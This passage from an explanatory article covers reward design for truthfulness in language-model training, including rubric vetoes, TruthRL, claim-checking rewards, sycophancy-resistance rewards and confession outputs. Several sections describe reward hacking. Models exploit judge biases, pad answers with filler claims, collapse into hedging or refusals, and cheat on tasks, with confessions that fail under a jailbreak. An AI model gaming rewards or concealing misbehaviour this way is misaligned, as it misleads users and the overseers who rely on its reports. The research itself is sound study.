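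Vetoes also have drawbacks. A wrong date in the history of burn treatment would cancel the reward as completely as the advice about butter. Short answers become safer than useful ones, because every additional claim is another chance of a zero. And if all the sampled answers to a hard question contain an error, they all get 0 and give GRPO no training signal. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar problem when it merged all the criteria into a single group. In about two-thirds of the sets of answers, every answer then received the same reward.

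The developer can avoid relying on the judge's medical knowledge by vetoing specific errors, such as any recommendation to put butter on a burn. Even a judge that would otherwise mark this advice as correct can detect it. ProRubric's failure clauses work this way, though each one cancels only its own group's points. But a rubric can list only the errors that its author foresees and recognizes as errors. A general veto on false claims doesn't list specific errors, so it needs a judge that can check facts or a separate reward based on fact-checking.

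## Does giving accuracy its own reward work?

Developers have based separate accuracy rewards on human ratings, on answer keys and search results, and on comparisons between a model's own answers. Some of these sources measure accuracy, while others measure something that usually accompanies it, and keeping a score separate doesn't correct its errors. Most methods also combine the accuracy score with other scores before training, and some ways of combining them lose the separate information about accuracy.

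### Asking raters to score correctness

A reward model can return several numbers instead of one. In an early version from 2023, fine-grained human feedback, raters marked the irrelevant, false and incomplete parts of an answer, and researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of mark. ArmoRM, which has 19 outputs, followed in 2024. More recent designs often share one network. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which scores research questions, leaves a language model unchanged and trains a small output module on people's ratings of each quality.

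Separate outputs can improve training even if the developer later combines them. *Pragma-VL* (2026) compared three reward models for a chatbot that answers questions about images. The best one had separate outputs for helpfulness, harmlessness and overall quality, all trained in parallel. Training the outputs in two stages helped the chatbot only slightly, and a reward model with a single output left it far below its starting level.

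But a separate correctness output will still reward persuasiveness if raters mistake it for correctness. Suppose raters can't check the coughing advice and judge its correctness mostly by how convincing it is, giving a rating of $0.3T + 0.7P$. The curt correction, with $T = 1$ and $P = 0.3$, gets 0.51. The warm falsehood, with $T = 0$ and $P = 0.9$, gets 0.63. A correctness output trained on these ratings ranks the falsehood higher, even if the developer ignores every other output. The correction ranks higher only if truth gets more than 37.5% of the weight in the rating.

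*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains separate scores for individual qualities alongside an ordinary preference score. Its theory assumes that the quality scores and the preference score tend to rise together, because better answers are usually better in several ways. This is reasonable on average, but it fails when an accurate answer is blunt or a false one is pleasing.

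Duan and colleagues try to split a learned reward into parts without asking raters for separate scores. Their Bayesian non-negative reward model still computes a weighted sum, but the entries of the answer's vector and the weights cannot be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero. The few that remain are easier to interpret. Since no entry can subtract from the score, an error can lower it only by reducing an entry that would have added to it.

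The method made the score less sensitive to length but barely more accurate at ranking answers. On the Hard pairings of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the richer style, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. On the Normal pairings, where the styles match, accuracy only rose from 61.7% to 62.1%.

Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 describe the most important entries and found seven recurring themes, including safety refusals, step-by-step guidance and incomplete code. Factual accuracy was not among them. Only four of the seven themes appeared in all five training setups, and in one setup a single entry counted towards three themes. Splitting a reward after the fact can only recover distinctions present in the raters' choices, which may not include factual accuracy.

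### Rewarding "I don't know"

Scoring answers against an answer key keeps raters' beliefs out of the reward, at least on questions with short, known answers. But the obvious reward, 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, penalizes admitting ignorance as much as answering wrongly, so a chatbot that doesn't know the answer might as well guess.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, add a third value:

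$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\ 0 & \text{if the model declines to answer,}\\ -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

They train with GRPO, which gives each answer in a group an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)},$$

which is positive if its reward is above the group's average. Suppose one answer in a group of two is wrong and the other is "I don't know". Under the two-way reward both get −1, so neither has an advantage. Under the three-way reward, declining is above average and becomes more likely. If the other answer is correct, declining is below average and becomes less likely. The same reward can therefore teach a model to decline questions it can't answer and attempt those it can.

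A model with probability $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $p - (1-p)$ for answering, which is positive when $p$ is above 50%. A developer who wants more caution can increase the penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer scores −4, answering is worthwhile only when $p$ is above 80%.

Wei and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four sets of factual questions. The table gives the model's average results when it could read retrieved documents.

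| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The three-way reward produced 7.8 percentage points fewer correct answers than the two-way reward, but also 28.9 points fewer wrong ones. Without retrieved documents, it reduced correct answers slightly, from the untrained model's 32.1% to 31.0%, and wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%. The paper's main measure of truthfulness is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. This equals the average reward, so it would improve if training worked at all, which makes the fall in wrong answers the more useful result.

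### Checking an answer claim by claim

Most replies are too long to match against a key. To score them, a language model first splits the reply into separate factual claims. A search engine or database then supplies evidence for each claim, and a second model decides whether the evidence supports it. If $S$ of the $T$ claims have support, the answer's precision is $S/T$. (Here $T$ is the number of claims, not accuracy.)

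Precision alone favours very short answers, since one safe claim earns a perfect score. Designers therefore add a reward for detail. FactGRPO, a method from 2026, uses

$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda_1 \log(1+S) + \lambda_2 J,$$

where $J$ is an AI judge's rating of relevance and the two $\lambda$s are weights. Even the first term favours detail. If a reply to the coughing man makes one claim, that coughing won't stop a heart attack, it earns $1/2 = 0.5$. A reply with ten claims, four of them false, earns $6/11 = 0.55$. And if the short reply adds three facts about the chambers of the heart, it rises to $4/5 = 0.8$ without helping him at all.

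### Five methods compared

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce FactGRPO and four other methods. The original papers had all reported gains, but they used different models, data and measures.

| Method | What raises the reward |
|---|---|
| FLAME | A larger share of supported claims |
| FactAlign | More supported claims and higher precision than the model's average, plus a score for each sentence |
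| KnowRL | 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining, −1 for an error, plus terms for format and checked facts |
| FactGRPO | The formula above |
| FAITH | From −2 to 2 points, depending partly on whether the model seems to know the answer |

None of the published results held up in full. FLAME improved the accuracy of biographies but, contrary to its paper's claim, reduced helpfulness. Its answers won 37.7% of comparisons on a general benchmark, compared with the published 51.2%. The published FactAlign model beat its starting model, but a version retrained without part of the original training data did worse than its own starting model. KnowRL produced a model that refused everything when Amatya and colleagues used the released learning rate or skipped the first stage of training.

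To compare the five methods, they trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each. They tested the resulting models on short questions from TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, which contains difficult trivia. They also tested them on two tasks with longer answers, writing biographies and responding to Alpaca-Fact's varied requests for factual information.

| Method | TruthfulQA, correct | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, wrong | Biographies, precision | Alpaca-Fact, precision |
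|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 3.2% | 11.7% | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 3.2% | 15.5% | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 3.2% | 14.6% | 28.1% | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 5.2% | 53.4% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 4.9% | 95.1% | 37.4% | 10.1% |

No method significantly improved the share of correct short answers. FactGRPO raised the share of SimpleQA questions answered correctly by 1.8 percentage points, but it also declined far fewer questions, and the share answered incorrectly rose by 38 points. FLAME made fewer errors because it declined more often.

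Only two gains on the longer tasks were statistically significant, and both appeared after Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims from the count. One was in FAITH's precision on biographies, but those biographies averaged 0.6 claims each. FAITH's reward accepts any answer that appears within the reference answer, so a single correct word is enough, and the model had learned to answer that briefly. The other was FactGRPO's small gain, from 0.325 to 0.342, on a measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims.

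FactGRPO's reward also increased with the number of filler claims, which Amatya and colleagues define as claims that are true but don't address the request. This happened because the reward's relevance term was small compared with its term for supported claims. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for methods that wrote full answers. FactGRPO's biographies also contained slightly fewer claims than the untrained model's. Although filler raised the reward, these results don't show that training made the model produce more of it.

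Amatya and colleagues also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward gave higher scores to the untrained model's answers than to those of the model trained with that reward. Either training had not raised the reward on these prompts, or the gains did not carry over from the training data.

These negative results are limited because Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, adjusted only a small set of added weights, and left out TruthRL. They also gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its published training, so they can't rule out gains at full scale. Their comparison still removes much of the evidence that claim-checking rewards already work, because the published gains came from tests that couldn't be compared with one another.

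### Comparing answers with and without pressure

An answer that changes only because the user insists is suspect, even if nobody knows the truth. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) based a reward on this idea in *Pressure, What Pressure?*. For each of 800 questions, they had a language model write an opinion and two passages of evidence, one supporting the opinion and one opposing it. The chatbot first gave a baseline answer with each passage, without pressure from the user. In training, the user asserted the opinion with one of three levels of authority, and the reward compared the new answer with the baseline for the same passage.

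A small language model made the comparisons by estimating the probability that one text implies or contradicts another. The reward has five terms:

- Pressure resistance, $R_p$, is 1 minus the probability that the new answer contradicts the baseline.
- Context fidelity, $R_c$, is the probability that the baseline implies the new answer. It penalizes answers that ignore the evidence.
- Position consistency, $R_{pos}$, applies only when the evidence opposes the user. It is the probability that the baseline implies the answer minus the probability that they contradict each other, so a vague answer earns about 0.
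- The agreement penalty, $R_g$, is 1 for hedging, plus the probability that the user's opinion implies the answer.
- Factual correctness, $R_q$, applies only to mathematics and physics, and uses the same formula as context fidelity.

On factual questions the total is

$$R = \alpha R_q + \beta R_c + \gamma R_p + \varepsilon R_{pos} - \delta R_g,$$

with weights that Mohsin and colleagues chose by experiment. Since $R_q$ and $R_c$ have the same formula, this is really a sum of four measurements. The formula for factual correctness contains no answer key either. It rewards agreement with what the model said without pressure, so if the model already believed that muscle turns into fat, the reward would help it stick to that belief. The agreement penalty also applies when the evidence supports the user, and the other terms have to outweigh it.

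Training reduced sycophancy in all five models tested. On factual questions, the average probability that a model's answer under high pressure contradicted its answer under low pressure fell from 4.9% to 3.2% for Mistral-7B and from 1.6% to 1.5% for Qwen3. These measures use the same comparisons as the reward, so some improvement was likely. Sycophancy also fell by up to 17 points in a separate test in which the user suggests a wrong answer. This is better evidence because the training did not include that kind of pressure.

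In an early training run without a minimum length, the model's replies became short and noncommittal within 400 steps, which shows why the reward also needed a defence against hedging. Mohsin and colleagues prevented this by first training the model to imitate its own baseline answers and by penalizing large changes more heavily.

### Scoring answers against one another

The Bayesian truth serum scores answers without an answer key. The psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed it in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check. Respondents give an answer and predict how others will answer, and an answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents predicted.

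Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use 64 answers from the same model as the respondents. Each answer to a true-or-false question comes with a predicted percentage of "true" answers. If $\bar x_k$ is the share of the group that gives answer $k$ and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of the predictions for it, then an answer $k$ with prediction $y$ earns

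$$\log\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} + \sum_j \bar x_j \log\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}.$$

The first term rewards surprisingly common answers, and the second rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose a user insists that muscle turns into fat, and 40% of the group agrees. If everyone predicted that 50% would agree, the first term gives $\log(0.4/0.5) = -0.22$ for agreeing and $\log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18$ for disagreeing. But if everyone predicted that only 30% would agree, agreeing earns 0.29 and disagreeing earns −0.15. The reward works against sycophancy only once the predictions are good enough, and the second term is meant to make them so. When Mytsyk and colleagues removed that term, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question.

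With both terms, SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, changed its answer under pressure on 4% of questions, down from 23%. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Rewarding correct answers directly gave almost the same result. Supervised training on synthetic examples with known answers did slightly better, with 1% of answers changing, and used about an eightieth of the computation. The test had only 100 questions, so each percentage point is a single question.

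The effect was much weaker in four other models. Only Phi-3 clearly improved on the true-or-false questions, and Mytsyk and colleagues had to choose its best version by hand, using the correct answers. Llama, Qwen and Gemma changed their answers about as often as before.

The explanation for the effect is also uncertain. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as rewarding the full score, although that part of the score doesn't depend on the answer. A related method with stronger theoretical guarantees for small groups did not reduce sycophancy, while another with weaker guarantees did.

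Even a perfect truth serum would elicit only what the model believes. If all 64 answers share a misconception, comparing them won't reveal it. The score also can't distinguish a group that always tells the truth from one that always states the opposite, so Mytsyk and colleagues rely on models starting out closer to telling the truth.

### A separate report on the answer

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2025 to leave the main reward unchanged and add a second output. After answering, the model writes a "confession" that reports any misbehaviour in its answer, which is "rewarded solely for honesty". In a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced, the researchers compare confessing to using an anonymous tip line, except that the model also keeps any reward its misbehaviour earned. If a confession reduced the main reward, the model would have a reason to hide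 the misbehaviour.

Suppose a chatbot tells the frightened man to keep coughing because reassurance earns approval. Its confession might state that it endorsed the advice in order to comfort him and that the evidence doesn't support it. A developer could then learn something that the main score doesn't show. But the false answer still earns its full reward, so training may continue to favour it, and the man still receives it. In the terms used earlier, confessions could provide readability without giving truth priority.

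The blogger abhishuoza reproduced the approach on a small scale, with a model of about 8 billion parameters that had learned to cheat on its tasks. Training made its confessions more honest. They stayed honest when instructions pushed the model to conceal its behaviour, but not under an explicit jailbreak, a prompt designed to override a model's training. Honesty depended heavily on whether the model could verify its own work, so a confession would not reveal a falsehood the model had learned as fact, such as the coughing myth.

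A judge also has to decide whether a confession is honest. If the judge makes mistakes that the model can learn, Friedl and colleagues' argument applies, and the highest reward goes to whatever the judge would believe. If the model already tends to report its actions truthfully, training might still produce honest confessions, because it would only have to strengthen that tendency. But a consistent bias in the judge would work against this, and more training would not remove the bias.

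### Putting the scores back together

A confession has its own reward, but an accuracy score for the main answer is still combined with other scores that can offset it. Suppose a group contains two answers, one accurate but cold and the other warm but false, with accuracy and warmth scores of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. An equal-weight sum gives both a reward of 1. Both rewards equal the group average, so both answers have an advantage of 0, and the model learns nothing from the accuracy score even though it was correct.

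*GDPO* (2026) addresses a related problem by normalizing each reward within the group before adding them. Suppose one of two answers meets no criterion and the other meets one. With ordinary GRPO, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer meets two criteria, its total reward and the spread both double, so the advantages stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, calls this loss of information "reward collapse". GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, so an answer that is better in two ways has more influence on training.

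GDPO doesn't break the tie between the cold truth and the warm falsehood, though. The truth gets 0.71 for accuracy and −0.71 for warmth, and the falsehood gets the reverse, so both totals are still 0.

Normalizing also changes what the developer's weights mean. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that a reward that varies a lot can dominate an ordinary sum even if the other rewards have substantial weights. Dividing each reward by its spread prevents this, but it also magnifies rewards that rarely vary. For example, a group of eight answers might include four true ones and only one warm one, which is false. With weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.8 for warmth, each true answer scores 1 and the warm answer scores 0.8. The standard deviations are 0.5 for accuracy and 0.33 for warmth. After normalizing, accuracy gives the true answers an advantage of $1/0.5 = 2$, but warmth gives the false one an advantage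 of $0.8/0.33 = 2.4$, so the false answer now scores highest because warmth was rare in that group.

Multiplying the scores is another option. *DuaShepherd* (2025), which scores steps in mathematical reasoning, multiplies the probability that the steps so far are correct by their potential to lead to a solution. Both factors concern correctness, so a low value for either is a good reason for a low reward. Multiplying accuracy by warmth would give no reward to a completely false answer, however warm, but it would also give none to an accurate answer that scored zero for warmth.

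A truth-first gate avoids this by letting style count only after an answer passes the accuracy check. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* uses a reward of this form for mathematics:

$$R = \frac{R_C\,(w_c + w_r R_{RQ} + w_k S_{conc})}{w_c + w_r + w_k},$$

where $R_C$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, $R_{RQ}$ measures the quality of the reasoning and $S_{conc}$ measures conciseness. A wrong answer gets 0 and a correct one gets at least $w_c/(w_c+w_r+w_k)$, so truth comes first for any positive $w_c$. *ReCal* (2026), which trains a system to choose between language models, similarly adds its secondary rewards only above a threshold of correctness.

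All of these guarantees assume that the accuracy check is right. The table shows what happens when it isn't, with $T$ again standing for accuracy and $W$ for warmth. The last column gives the share of errors the checker can miss, at random, before the warm falsehood earns more on average, if the checker also wrongly rejects 10% of true answers.

| Reward | Cold truth | Warm falsehood, caught | Warm falsehood, missed | Tolerable share of missed errors |
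|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T + W$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | None |
| $T + 0.8W$ | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 10% |
| $T \times W$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| $T(1 + 0.8W)$, a gate | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 50% |

The gate tolerates more random mistakes than any other rule in the table. But all the rules, including the rubric veto, fail if the checker shares the user's false belief.

Like a minimum threshold for honesty, a gate that rejects only false claims lets refusals and evasive replies through, and these then receive the full reward for warmth. Scoring answers only as right or wrong also gives a model little to learn from. In pilot runs for the mathematics paper, models trained on detailed scores for their reasoning performed better on the task than one trained only on whether the final answer was correct.

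The remaining option is to limit the average rate of falsehoods, as Dai and colleagues did for harm. Such a limit lets occasional serious errors through and is also sensitive to false alarms. If the limit is 2% but the checker wrongly flags 5% of true answers, a chatbot that only told the truth would still exceed it. The algorithm would keep raising its penalty for falsehood until the chatbot switched to replies that the checker doesn't flag, such as refusals.

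### Where fact-checking runs out

VeriScore, the automatic checker used for the longer answers, often rejects true claims. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims and compared their labels with VeriScore's verdicts. Where both people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It marks a claim as unsupported if a search finds no evidence, so it treats obscure true claims the same way as invented ones. Training a model on these verdicts gives it an incentive to avoid true claims that are poorly documented.

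Measured precision also depends on the source used to check facts. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web searches, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote full answers, and their ranking changed. This drop was larger than the effect of most of the training methods.

Some claims can't be checked against any source. If a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, for example, neither a search engine nor a chatbot can confirm it. The accurate reply is that nobody knows yet, but a claim checker rewards supported statements and gives no credit for recognizing that a question is open. To reward "I don't know", a developer must first identify the questions for which it is the right answer. TruthRL avoids this problem because its training questions have known answers.

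Claim-by-claim checks also miss replies that mislead with true statements, like the warm model's answer about the Moon landings. To catch these, the checker has to compare the reply with what a well-informed person would have included. This requires judging relevance and emphasis, and the judge may again prefer the answer that sounds best.

Checking also takes a lot of computation. The untrained Llama model made about 28 claims per biography, and VeriScore compares each claim with ten search results. If a training algorithm sampled eight biographies for each prompt, the checker would have to process more than 2,000 search results before the model could learn from that prompt. A developer could train a faster model to imitate the checker, but its score would be another learned reward, and the chatbot could learn to exploit the imitator's mistakes.
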